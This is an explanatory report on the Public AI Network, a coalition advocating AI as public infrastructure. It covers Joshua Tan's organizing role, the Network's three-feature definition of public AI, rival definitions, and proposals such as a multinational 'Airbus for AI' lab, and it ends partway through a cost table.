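# The Public AI Network and Joshua Tan's role in organizing it

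## How the Network formed, who belongs to it and what it does

The Public AI Network is a coalition of researchers, policy advocates and institutions that wants societies to build and run AI as public infrastructure, like highways, libraries and electricity grids. It began in California in the summer of 2023. Joshua Tan, one of its three founders, is a mathematician and computer scientist who had earlier co-founded Metagov, a research group that studies the design of institutions. The Network is not connected to PublicAI, a blockchain data company.

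In early 2025, the Public AI Network's site listed four aims: to bring public capacity into debates about AI design, policy and funding, to coordinate machine-learning researchers so that public AI becomes easier to build, to support the policymakers and engineers trying to build it, and to organize a wider movement. The Network probably added the last aim later, since the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Network* (2024), a directory entry from that May, does not include it.

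In its white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*, the Public AI Network (2024) argued that a few firms with no accountability to the public control the development of AI, and that the economics of the industry favor further concentration. Computing power, data, legal compliance and specialist staff are all expensive, and a firm with many users can use their feedback to improve its systems. The Network expected the low prices of the early years to end once customers could not easily leave, as had happened with social media and app stores. It did not trust regulation to fix this, arguing that rules can slow a technology down but don't let citizens steer it, and that companies often withdraw from a regulated market rather than change their plans.

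Strong open-weight models are free to download, but someone has to pay to run them. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), whether or not it also publishes the data and code. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every request uses computing power. A developer pays for a training run once, but whoever offers the model to the public pays for every question users ask, and for a large model must rent or own servers full of specialised chips. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), a paper Tan co-wrote, therefore argues that open source AI needs public infrastructure and institutions to deliver it. In Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), the team behind a service that grew out of the Network compares this kind of public provision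 to a water or electric utility.

That service is an attempt at a public option, meaning a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them. The white paper's examples are the US Postal Service, which works alongside private couriers, and the BBC, which works alongside commercial broadcasters. The reasoning is that a cheap, good public AI service would put pressure on private firms because their customers could leave. This depends heavily on the service being good, since one that few people would choose would put no pressure on those firms.

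### The founding

The phrase "public AI" is slightly older than the coalition. The white paper tentatively credits the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders with coining it in a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Policy*.

The fullest account of what followed is *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), a review by Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme. That summer Tan, Nick Garcia of the US advocacy group Public Knowledge and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project started talking about public AI at DWeb Camp, the Internet Archive's conference in a redwood forest for people who want a decentralized web. Each had been working separately on part of what became the Network. They met again in July at AI Palace, a week-long gathering at Bückeburg Palace in Germany, where they laid the groundwork for the white paper. In the autumn they started a Slack group. The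 Network's own site instead features a wiki page that anyone can edit, which it labels "where it all began".

The Network's first months were mostly talks and social evenings. Its calendar lists a seminar at New York University in September 2023, a talk at an Internet Archive event a week later, and three evenings at Newspeak House, a London venue, between October and January. Tan organized at least one of these evenings with Brandon Jackson of Metagov, the writer Laurie Penny and Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute. The invitation, Metagov's *Public & Civic AI Social*, offered pizza and a discussion of what it would mean to create a public option for AI.

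*An Alternative to Regulation*, a paper by Vincent, Bau and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2023, discusses whether governments could build AI themselves. It describes an effort already under way to develop models that public bodies would fund, provide and govern, and offers machine-learning researchers a roadmap for helping. Tan is the last of its four authors. The Network held a dinner at the same conference.

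Aspen Digital became involved through B Cavello, its director of emerging technologies, who sat on Metagov's board and heard about the work there. In late 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation gave Aspen Digital money to build coalitions in neglected areas of AI policy, and Aspen Digital used it for public AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also supported the work. Aspen Digital did not state the sums in its review.

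### Tan's part and the others'

Tan came to work on institutions through abstract mathematics. The Ash Center's profile of him as a Harvard policy fellow for 2026–27, *Joshua Tan*, lists a doctorate and a postdoc at Oxford and fellowships at Stanford, Princeton and MIT. He applies category theory and sheaf theory, branches of mathematics concerned with how parts combine into wholes, to the design of complex systems, from AI to human organizations. He has also done more practical research on how online communities govern themselves. His funders have included the US National Science Foundation and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain.

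*Joshua Tan*, a speaker page for the 2022 Devcon conference, lists Tan as Metagov's executive director. By early 2025 he was its research director, but it is unclear whether he still holds that post. His Ash Center profile lists him as research director but puts his founding of Metagov under "previously". A newer biography at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for internet research, mentions only the founding, also under "previously". Both profiles list first a job at Current AI, a nonprofit that funds and builds public-interest AI.

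Tan is an organizer, co-author and frequent speaker for the Network. He runs its research seminar with Cavello and Krasodomski, serves as the seminar's contact, and gave its opening sessions with Klein. He spoke on AI as public infrastructure at a Foresight Institute workshop in 2024, and made the case for public AI to a diplomatic audience in UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, a recorded conversation with Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who gave the keynote at the Network's Washington launch, told the audience that "Josh" had asked him to come, and credited Tan with the idea of cultivating a new ecology of AI to complement the private one.

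None of this makes Tan the Network's head. The white paper has eight authors, from Metagov, the Aspen Institute, Public Knowledge, the Berkman Klein Center, Chatham House and the design group Boundary Object Studio. Jackson is listed first and Tan fourth, but the eight authors ask readers to cite the Network as a body. The Berkman Klein Center's *public ai* (2024) attributes the same paper to "SJ Klein and colleagues", which is weak evidence about who did most, since Klein was affiliated with the centre. Tan's biographies say that he leads product and strategy "at the movement for public AI", which is wider than the Network.

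Aspen Digital did much of the routine work. It started by interviewing people in the young network about what they lacked, and many asked for someone to run projects, plan strategy and keep track of who was doing what. So its staff brought the core members together every week, wrote agendas, ran strategy calls and coordinated grant applications. In its review, Aspen Digital calls this work "unglamorous" and credits it with making the Network more durable. It is judging its own contribution there, and its account of the founding isn't an outsider's either, because Cavello sits on Metagov's board. Still, the claim is plausible, because coalitions of busy people with other jobs often collapse when nobody handles the administration.

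### Who counts as a member

In October 2025 Aspen Digital said the Network had over 350 members, but it did not define membership. In early 2025 the Network's site invited newcomers to sign up for a newsletter, join a Google Group or write in, which suggests that joining was easy. The site described the Slack group as a meeting place for experts from public AI projects, think tanks and civil society. The 350 are most likely people in channels like these, ranging from very active participants to people who only read the messages.

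By a narrower count, Aspen Digital brought together more than 150 people from more than 100 organizations at five in-person meetings over two years. The launch at the Library of Congress alone drew 79 people from over 60 organizations, so the other four meetings must have been fairly small or have drawn many of the same people.

By kind of institution, the groups that the Network thanks for operational support or lists as organizers fall roughly as follows:

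- research groups, such as Metagov and the AI Objectives Institute
- think tanks and policy advocates, among them Aspen Digital, Chatham House, Public Knowledge and the European group Open Future
- organizations of the open web, including the Internet Archive, Mozilla and Code for Science and Society

Universities take part mostly through individual researchers. When people from the Network sent the US government a joint comment on its AI plans, Public Knowledge's *Public AI Letter on National AI Action Plan* listed "community members" from Simon Fraser University in Canada and two smaller groups, CyberKind AI and the Solarpunk AI Initiative, among others. Staff from public laboratories that train models, such as AI Sweden and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, take part mainly as invited speakers. Some may well be in the Slack group, but the core organizers are people who study and argue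 for public AI.

The Network seems to have no legal form of its own. Its site in early 2025 listed no officers, bylaws or votes. The movement's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Public AI*, describes the movement as "not a single organization but a union of independent projects", and the Network as the coalition among them. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Google Group* (2024) lists Metagov as the mailing list's parent organization. Metagov is also the fiscal sponsor of the inference service, meaning it receives and administers money for a project that has no legal body of its own. Public AI's *About us* calls the Network that service's "sister project". The Rockefeller and McGovern grants went to Aspen Digital for its share of the work, and the review mentions no grant to the Network itself.

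Because the Network is loosely organized, an institution's name next to the Network's usually means that somebody who works there took part. The white paper states that it does not represent the views of its authors' institutions, such as Chatham House and the Aspen Institute.

Members also run projects under their own names. In one, the Library of Congress, Metagov and Public Knowledge worked with the state libraries of Utah and New Jersey to bring community-based AI services to public libraries. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Building Public AI with Libraries* reproduces their call for six to eight libraries to join a pilot in 2025–26.

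### The events

The Network made its public debut on 14 August 2024 at the Library of Congress in Washington. It hosted an invitation-only day with the Library, Metagov and Aspen Digital for people from government, universities, technology and civil society. The authors released the white paper for the occasion. The stated purpose was to lay a foundation for public alternatives and complements to private AI systems in the United States.

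In his keynote, Lessig said that he would have to put hope aside. He argued that the US government had failed to make good use even of ordinary web technology, and that private firms had too little reason to guard against the harm their AI might do to others. He had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and in the company's internal files he found engineers proposing safer designs and losing whenever safety conflicted with user engagement. Once engagement had become the business model of the internet, nobody could persuade the companies to abandon it. AI firms in August 2024 had not yet settled how they would make money, and Lessig's main point was that something public should be built before they did. He called for massive new funding but thought Washington was very unlikely to provide it.

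Aspen Digital also co-hosted a dinner to present the idea to venture capitalists and startups. The Network's calendar also lists a meeting on the design of public AI at the Rockefeller Foundation's Washington office that October, and smaller gatherings in London, Bückeburg and Warsaw during the year.

In February 2025 the organizers went to Paris, where governments were meeting for the AI Action Summit. Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress* (2025) announces a 90-minute session on 11 February, an official side event of the summit, organized by Chatham House, Stichting Internet Archive, Aspen Digital, the AI Objectives Institute, Public Knowledge, Metagov and Open Future. Krasodomski chaired the session. Most speakers came from public institutions that were building something, including AI Sweden, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, the ETH AI Center in Zurich and the Barcelona Supercomputing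 Center; Jackson and Tan spoke for Metagov. The plan was to compare early results and then agree on shared problems, from computing power and data to model auditing. Around the same time, Aspen Digital, Stichting Internet Archive and the Network ran Public AI House, a gathering space for researchers, advocates and builders, and Aspen Digital held a workshop on whether AI complements human labour or substitutes for it. Aspen Digital's review has no attendance figures for Paris.

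The online *Public AI Seminar* ran between meetings, and its listing shows three seasons with 28 guest sessions. The first season, in January and February 2024, opened with Schneier on a public option for AI. Later sessions featured the economist Diane Coyle on public options for technology, the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman on antimonopoly, and case studies of two public models, BritGPT (a British proposal) and AuroraGPT (a US government laboratory's project). The second season ran from August to October 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke on a network of publicly funded AI labs, and people behind the Southeast Asian model SEA-LION and the Swedish model GPT-SW3 described their work. The third season, from April to June 2025, turned to artists and creative workers. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that generative AI is not useful for making art, and the novelist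 Kim Stanley Robinson gave the final session. Aspen Digital co-hosted the second and third seasons.

The Public AI Network held a more informal gathering at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in Vancouver in July 2025. It invited people for drinks at the offices of its co-host, Internet Archive Canada, to talk about Canada's plans for its own AI, public investment and startups (Public AI Network, *Oh Canada! An AI Happy Hour @ ICML 2025*, 2025). The event page shows 38 guests.

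The extended membership first met as a group in September 2025, on a video call that Cavello hosted (Aspen Digital, *Public AI Community Call*, 2025). Tan presented the inference service, and others spoke for a few minutes each about projects such as third-party audits of models (Klein), a platform for evaluating AI and a speculative fiction contest. In its invitation, *Public AI Q3 Quarterly Call*, the Public AI Network welcomed anyone building or "dreaming about" public AI and promised a quarterly series. The invitation records 74 participants. If all of them were members, that was about a fifth of the membership that Aspen Digital reported a month later.

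Aspen Digital admits that the results of these meetings are harder to establish. It had usually surveyed participants right after an event, when they could say whether they had enjoyed it but not whether anything had come of it. It also had difficulty tracking outputs that began in meetings and network conversations, and proposes in its review to ask people again three to six months later. The strongest sign of influence in the review is a count of over 20 references to the white paper in academic publications, civil society papers and personal blog posts. This is evidence that people outside the Network were reading the paper, but not that the meetings led to any particular collaboration.

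There is less evidence for 2026. When Schneier and a co-author wrote about Switzerland's public language model that February, Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) introduced Tan as the inference service's product lead. Aspen Digital's *What makes a “good” data center?* covers a two-hour online event on 10 September, which Cavello moderated, about computing infrastructure as public AI, from tiny distributed networks to publicly owned utilities. The year is almost certainly 2026, because Aspen Digital's *Our Events* lists the event among that year's conferences. Aspen Digital hosted it under its own name.

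## What the Network means by public AI

The Network counts an AI system as public if everyone can use it free or at cost, if the public has ultimate control over how it develops, and if its funding and governance keep it available permanently. Many people take "public AI" to mean AI that a government owns, but the Network's definition doesn't require state ownership. A state-owned system would fail the definition if ordinary people couldn't use it or had no influence over it.

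The definition comes from the Public AI Network's white paper. Its eight authors are Jackson, Tan, Cavello, Garcia, Klein, Krasodomski, Eleanor Tursman of the Aspen Institute and Flynn Devine of Boundary Object Studio. They worked on the definition in public conversations the Network hosted before the August 2024 launch, and revised the paper that October.

### The origin of the phrase

Schneier and Sanders probably coined the phrase "public AI", but the idea is older. Vincent and colleagues trace it to a 2019 *New York Times* opinion piece that called for a public research consortium.

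Schneier and Sanders wanted something narrower than the Network does. Their 2023 essay, reprinted on Schneier on Security as *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, called for a program that the US government would fund and direct, using experts in federal agencies. They welcomed open models built by nonprofits and universities but did not accept them as a substitute, because donors and leaders can change their minds without asking the public. They cited OpenAI, which they thought had effectively abandoned its nonprofit origins. They were willing to leave chips, data centers and consumer applications in private hands. By March 2024, in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen argued for publicly owned computing infrastructure as well as publicly owned models.

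The Public AI Network kept the phrase "public AI" but dropped the condition that government build it. According to a footnote, the authors wanted "public" to unite a coalition around the common good. They give states the leading role, but also want to include public-spirited developers and the many groups who rarely get a say in technology. They hope the word can be "vague but exciting", which is what Tim Berners-Lee's manager at CERN wrote on his proposal for the World Wide Web. The broader meaning suits a coalition of think tanks, web archives and research groups, since requiring state ownership would have excluded some members' projects.

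But "public" is a broad word and easy to misread. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), an explainer from the week before the Paris summit, first described public AI as the idea that governments need to build AI infrastructure that they own and control, then corrected this by adding that it doesn't have to be just governments.

### The three features

The Public AI Network calls its definition a "minimum viable set of requirements". The Network thought existing terms such as "responsible AI", "open source AI" and "democratic AI" described good ambitions but left out too much about how developers build a system and for whom. Companies had already begun to adopt those terms for their own purposes. The Network insists on all three features together because it expected companies to do the same with "public AI" while still deciding who gets access.

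Public access means that a system should expand access to essential capabilities, level the playing field, and be available to everyone for free or at cost. The argument is that some capabilities matter so much for taking part in public life that everyone should have them. Its precedents include the flat rate that the US government set for letters in 1851 and England's National Health Service, which is free at the point of use. Publishing a model's code is not enough, because people may still lack money, equipment or a model that works in their language. Access also covers the ingredients for building AI, such as data and computing power, and new services that private firms would price as luxuries, such as legal advice. The danger is dependence on a monopoly, because if much of the economy runs on one company's model, a price rise or an outage at that company can cause failures everywhere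 else.

Public accountability, as the Network defines it, requires a system to put public benefit first, stay aligned with the public's goals and values, and leave ultimate control with the public. The Network notes that few technologists oppose the common good, but very few firms invite the public into development or change course when it objects. Audits, regulation and transparency rules mostly act on a developer from outside. The Network wants people to participate during development, before harm occurs, and to have the power to make developers change direction rather than only being consulted. It suggests that in a healthy democracy a public regulator could provide the oversight, or a public institution could develop the system itself. It also mentions data trusts, cooperatives and citizens' assemblies. Sometimes control would mean not building a feature. For example, a public might decide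 that its model should refuse tasks with a high risk of use in disinformation campaigns, or that the provider may never share user data with advertisers.

The authors use the BBC as their model of a body with a public mission and the independence to pursue it. They also want binding oversight. These aims conflict whenever the public, or the government acting for it, dislikes an independent body's decision, and the authors say only that builders must balance them.

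The Network's definition of public AI includes permanent public goods. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. A published model file comes close to meeting this definition, but a running service does not, because inference costs money. For this reason, *If open source is to win, it must go public* describes the most advanced models as "impure" public goods and compares them to a lighthouse that ship owners pay for through dues.

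The Public AI Network asks that such goods have lasting funding and maintenance, reward shared effort, and resist private enclosure, in which a company takes control of something people built in common. It cites Twitter and Reddit as warnings. Users gave both platforms years of free work because they seemed like public spaces, but the owners later needed a financial return. The Network also cites Britain's privatized water companies, which it accuses of taking profits from money meant for repairs. It fears that AI companies under financial pressure would cut fact-checking and safety work first, as some had already cut their AI ethics teams.

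They separate the cost of building a system from the cost of running it. A state, a philanthropist or a public-private partnership could pay to build it, provided that the funder cannot use the investment to take control later. Transparent usage fees or public subsidies could cover the running costs, perhaps with lower prices for disadvantaged groups. In a slide deck from that November, *Expanding Access to Public AI Models*, Jackson (2024) added a condition from the history of utilities. Like any firm, a utility charges customers to cover its costs, but it creates special public value if it reinvests its revenue in the networks it depends on. For AI, that would presumably mean paying for the data, code and open models that a service uses.

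The August 2024 version called this feature "Permanently Public". The October revision changed the title to "Permanent Public Goods", and the version history gives no reason. Most likely, the old title seemed to require public ownership forever, which was not the intent. The new title applies "permanent" to the dataset, model or service, regardless of who runs it.

### Two products that fail

A free commercial chatbot does best on access, since anyone with a phone and a connection can use it, though the company may later charge for it. It fails on accountability. Users can complain or leave, and a government can regulate the company, but the company's owners and managers decide what to build. It also fails on permanence, since the company can withdraw the service at any time. *If open source is to win, it must go public* answers the objection that cheap chatbots already serve everyone by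 saying that "access is not governance".

A downloadable open-weight model from a private company has different strengths and weaknesses. Researchers and startups can study and adapt it, which helps them compete. Most people can't run a large model at home, though, so their access depends on whoever hosts it. People who download the model control their own copies, but the public has no say over the training data or the next version. Unlike the chatbot, a downloaded copy remains available when the company changes its plans. But Tan and his co-authors point out that the license for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, is explicitly revocable, and that Meta could stop releasing models at any time. The Network's white paper lists Llama alongside ChatGPT as a private model.

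Suppose instead that a public laboratory trains the model with public money. That removes much of the accountability problem but leaves a funding gap. The laboratory has a grant for training but no servers to run the model for the public, so it publishes the parameters. Hosting companies then run the model on their own machines and charge for each request. They keep the income, while the laboratory has to apply for another grant. The Public AI Network takes this point from a seminar talk by Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden about the Swedish model GPT-SW3. Users can benefit from this arrangement, because the hosts provide a real service and competition between them may keep prices low. But it fails the test of permanent public goods because it doesn't reward the people who made the model or pay for its successor.

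### What the definition leaves open

The white paper says each society should decide which capabilities are essential, and does not list them itself. It describes that decision as a chance for people to take charge of their future. Translation and basic tutoring would be easy choices. It is much harder to say whether everyone should have an agent that can do a day's programming, and the answer affects the cost enormously.

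The definition also does not specify who "the public" is. If Swedish taxpayers fund a model, the public that controls it is presumably Swedish. But "everyone" in the access test could mean everyone in Sweden or everyone in the world, and a worldwide service funded by Swedish taxpayers would need a different budget and probably a different form of control.

The white paper offers many mechanisms for control but sets no minimum. A citizens' assembly, for example, might be able to veto a release, or it might only write a report and have no real power. The paper's examples make the minimum harder to judge. Its chart of public models includes Falcon, which comes from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, where residents cannot vote out the government that controls the institute. Tan and his co-authors also list close government control of private companies, as in China, among the ways countries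 are building AI "in the public interest". Neither case seems to meet a test of ultimate public control unless control by the state is enough.

The paper is clearer about ownership. It describes public ownership as the simple solution in the past, but one that might not be feasible everywhere. It also accepts a company whose charter gives decisions to a representative body of citizens instead of shareholders. Few organizations have tried this with anything as expensive as a large AI model, so state ownership remains the best-understood way to qualify as public.

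### How other definitions compare

Tan later described public AI more loosely. In July 2025, he, Nicholas Vincent, Katherine Elkins and Sahlgren set out four principles in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. Public support means public money for running, refining and deploying models as well as for initial training. Public access means everyone can use, adapt and build with competitive models. Public governance means institutions accountable to the public host and maintain the models. Private commitments are promises about openness, safety and community control that governments encourage or require companies to make.

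The list of accountable institutions includes universities and nonprofits, which Schneier and Sanders had rejected as substitutes for government. Accountability replaces "ultimate control" and is a weaker demand. The principles omit the white paper's call for access free or at cost, but add that the models should be competitive, which matters if anyone is to choose them. The principle on private commitments is new and gives companies a role in public AI that the white paper's three features did not.

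Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published its version of public AI, *Creating a public counterpoint for AI*, in September 2024, a month after the Network's launch. The paper calls for an ecosystem built around public goods, public orientation and public use. These mean, roughly, open resources that anyone can build on, attention to people whom the market serves badly, and applications in the public interest that companies neglect. Mozilla is describing a parallel sector that can run on non-commercial incentives, so its terms work better as goals for a movement than as a test of whether one product is public AI. Mozilla is also warier of the state than the Network is, and does not want either big technology companies or national governments to decide AI's future alone.

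Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed alternative, the *Public AI* white paper, in May 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it with support from Open Future. The paper judges AI infrastructure by its attributes (whether it is open and accessible), its functions (whether it serves public goals) and control (whether the public governs, funds or produces it). Like the Network, Sieker and colleagues do not require state ownership, but they grade projects on six levels instead of passing or failing them. The groups overlap, since Jackson reviewed the paper for the Network and the Network thanks Tarkowski in its own white paper.

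| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial components | PyTorch, AI software that Meta released | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Commercial infrastructure | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 4. Public components | Common Voice, Mozilla's voice dataset | High | Moderate to high | High |
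| 5. Full system on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least over computing |
| 6. Full public system | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The scheme is not entirely consistent. Sieker and colleagues call public control the minimum necessary condition for publicness, yet levels 1 and 2 have little of it. They also have trouble fitting the Network's features into their categories, listing permanent public goods under attributes in their comparison table but connecting the idea to public control in their text. The text seems closer to the Network's meaning, since a fully open system can still lack funding for next year.

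### A strict test or a scale

Under a strict minimum test, a company can't call its chatbot public AI just because it is free, and a government can't do so just because it paid for the model. But very little passes. In its 2024 chart, the Public AI Network wrote "None, yet" under public AI utilities, meaning complete services that could compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. A pass-or-fail test also puts OLMo, whose developers publish its data, code and parameters, in the same category as a closed chatbot. A ministry choosing between two imperfect projects would learn little from the result.

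The scale would help that ministry more. It shows that OLMo lacks public computing power, and that a public supercomputer may lack rules about who can use it and for what. But it also includes Meta for releasing PyTorch, which is the kind of unearned credit the Network wanted to prevent. A single ranking also hides choices about what matters most. OLMo ranks above Common Voice despite weaker public control, because Sieker and colleagues value complete systems over separate components.

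The Network's test is also less strict in practice than it looks. It sets no threshold for "ultimate control", so two people could apply it to the same university-run model and reach opposite answers.

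## What the Network and its members ask of governments

The Network asks governments to invest in AI but does not name a sum. Its members have made more specific proposals in their own names. The most ambitious is from Tan and three co-authors, who ask middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan to found an AI lab together, as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus.

### Three kinds of public investment

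The Public AI Network's white paper divides the investments into shared building blocks, complete public services, and new goods that markets neglect.

The building blocks are computing power, data, models to adapt, and common standards, which any developer needs to make an AI system. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, is one of the paper's examples. The worry is that a company that owns every layer, from the data center to the app, can squeeze rivals who have to rent one layer from it. A public supplier at each layer gives those rivals an alternative. Governments can also back standards that keep the layers separate, as TCP/IP, the basic rules for sending data across the internet, did for networks. The Network would start with the most expensive components, because their cost keeps newcomers out.

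A complete public service would span the layers and compete directly with companies such as OpenAI. The Network cites Apple's 30% App Store cut as an example of what a dominant private platform can charge. Starting a public alternative could cost as much as starting a traditional utility. It would cost much less if public computing and data already existed, so it seems sensible to begin with those building blocks.

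The new goods are tools that companies have little reason to build, perhaps because the profit is too small or the legal risk too high. The white paper suggests a public tutor, very local weather forecasts and a medical adviser. Hospitals that hesitate to share data might share it for a public project with a clear medical goal. Parts of such projects can also be useful later. The internet still runs on techniques developed for ARPANET, a US government research network. But the new goods are probably the riskiest of the investments, since a government would have to choose the problem and then pay for a product that nobody has made yet.

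The Network wants governments to do all this alongside regulation. It considers outside audits and rules essential for private companies, but thinks regulators struggle to keep up with firms that know far more than they do. Public projects would train people who could later work as regulators, and could test safety practices that governments might then require of everyone. The Network also thinks that public infrastructure and standards work better early on than regulation does once a few firms control the market. The point about training future regulators is plausible, but it assumes that governments can hire good AI engineers.

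### Advocacy in North America

The white paper's main American examples are computing programs. One is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which in 2024 was a two-year federal pilot that gave researchers access to computers, datasets and models from government and private contributors. The Network describes the other two, Empire AI in New York and CalCompute in California, as local efforts to support economic development. It cites all three to show what public computing can look like, but does not ask Congress or a state legislature to pass a particular bill.

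There is no good reason to credit the Network with these programs either. The task force that planned NAIRR published its final report in January 2023, months before the Network began. California passed a law on CalCompute in 2025, but a mention in a white paper the year before is not evidence that the Network influenced the law. People from the Network did address the federal government directly, in the joint comment that Public Knowledge published on the government's AI action plan.

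Some people who use the phrase "public AI" don't use the Network's definition. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Ash Center, recommends that the US invest in publicly owned computing, data and models and recruit technical staff into government. The Network would agree with most of that. But the primer's definition, taken from a paper by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, also includes utility-style regulation of private AI companies.

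The Aspen Institute, a member, applied the Network's three-feature test to Canada's government-backed AI institutes in *Public AI in Canada's National AI Institutes* (De Luca-Baratta, 2025). This was a short analysis for general readers, not a submission to the Canadian government, and it pointed readers to the white paper. Tan also teaches the subject. InnovateUS listed him as a speaker, alongside Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, for *What is Public and Democratic AI and Why it Matters*, a one-hour workshop in November 2026, and gave his job as chief technology officer of "Current AI & Public AI".

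### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a multinational lab in August 2025. Tan and Jackson wrote the brief with Robin Berjon, an independent researcher affiliated with Metagov, and the economist Diane Coyle. They wrote under their own names, although the website of the service that grew out of the Network hosts the brief. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported Tan's work on it.

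The brief opens with how far behind the middle powers are in AI. ChatGPT had about 79.8% of the global consumer chatbot market in July 2025. The French company Mistral is probably the best-known alternative to American and Chinese AI companies, but its chatbot, Le Chat, had less than 4% of the market in France. Governments that support a national company also risk a foreign one buying it. The American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI after Silo benefited from Finnish and EU supercomputers.

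National laboratories don't have that problem, but Tan and colleagues think they are badly placed to make products. They have powerful computers but no risk capital, few people who know how to develop and sell software, and a strong fear of copyright lawsuits. Their budgets, such as $30 million for a model or $500 million for a data center, are also too small to produce a serious competitor to the leading labs. Research consortia such as the EU's OpenEuroLLM spread a fixed pot of money over as many as 20 research agendas. According to the brief, the result is publicly funded models that people don't use.

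Tan and colleagues compare the ways a country can get advanced AI on competitiveness, public value and sovereignty. Buying access to private American models gives the country a competitive product, but most of the value goes to the seller and the country gives up control. National labs and consortia provide public value and sovereignty but are not competitive. The Public AI Company is an attempt to achieve all three.

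Each country would choose an organization to take part. It could be a private company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, or something new. Together they would pool the work that benefits most from scale:

- building models, above all pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data
- computing power and expertise
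- branding and marketing
- a single product, with one interface for software developers instead of twenty

Each national organization would then adapt the shared models to its country's languages, culture and data, run them in local data centers, and deal with the country's citizens and politicians. The proposal compares these organizations to national airlines, which buy planes from Airbus but own and operate them.

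Tan and colleagues advise starting small, with four labs rather than twenty, and think even two would be enough for a pilot. Ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about $150,000 of computing time, with salaries extra. The brief puts the cost of training a leading model at $2 billion and advises against doing so at first, because good enough open models already exist. It recommends that the Company begin by finding local users for them.

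Most of the dangers the brief lists are political. Governments will want jobs and contracts for their own firms, and the brief cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project that infighting crippled, and the failed Swedish battery maker Northvolt. It therefore rules out permanent national quotas and calls for managers to decide on commercial grounds. Governments may also lose interest, as they did at times with the ITER fusion reactor and the Galileo satellite system. The brief also calls for milestones and a planned shutdown in case the Company fails to deliver.

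These safeguards make sense for a business, but they are hard to reconcile with the Network's definition of public AI. If managers are free to ignore political pressure, it is unclear how the public keeps ultimate control. The brief also does not require access to be free or at cost, so a Public AI Company could exist without meeting the definition. An appendix recommends that national organizations consider becoming public utilities, but leaves the choice to each country. A regulator would let such a utility earn a fixed return on its computers and data, and in exchange the utility would have to offer everyone an affordable service. Because AI hardware and models age quickly, the utility might have to recover its costs in two or three years, whereas a water company can take decades.

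In another appendix, Tan and colleagues point out where the comparison with Airbus fails. Anyone can now download a strong AI model, whereas nobody in 1965 could copy a Boeing 707. Airlines were also few and often close to their governments, so European states could help guarantee orders for Airbus. Because AI has hundreds of millions of users, Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to concentrate on supply, by paying for computing, talent and models. This seriously weakens the analogy, because guaranteed demand did much to make Airbus possible.

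The last appendix argues that depending on foreign AI is a security risk, since another government could order a company to cut off service. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes such a case from June 2026, when a US export-control order required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

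### Related proposals by members

In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, Jackson had already proposed something similar for one country, a "British AI Corporation" modeled on the BBC. The white paper cites the essay in its case for complete public services. A British corporation would need agreement from only one government, but it would face the problem of scale that the 2025 brief was written to solve.

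In October 2025, Tan and Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution presented the multinational plan to newspaper readers in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*. They propose that countries first expand the Public AI Inference Utility, the Network's sister project, which already offers public models online, and then found a shared lab to pre-train a family of open models and give them away. Taylor and Tan estimate that participating labs and companies could move up to 70% of their pre-training budgets to adapting models and getting people to use them, but they don't show how they reached that number. They think cooperation is the best choice for middle powers whether AI progress stalls, continues to human-level intelligence or ends in a financial crash. That seems too strong, because if progress stalls, cheap open models may be all that most countries need.

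### What a frontier lab would cost

The brief gives no total budget for the Company. The best available comparison is an estimate by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, of what it would take for a group of democracies to match the leading American labs. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts it at roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
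|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centers for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Temporary computing until the data centers are ready | $25 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
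| Access to American AI coding agents | $3 billion |

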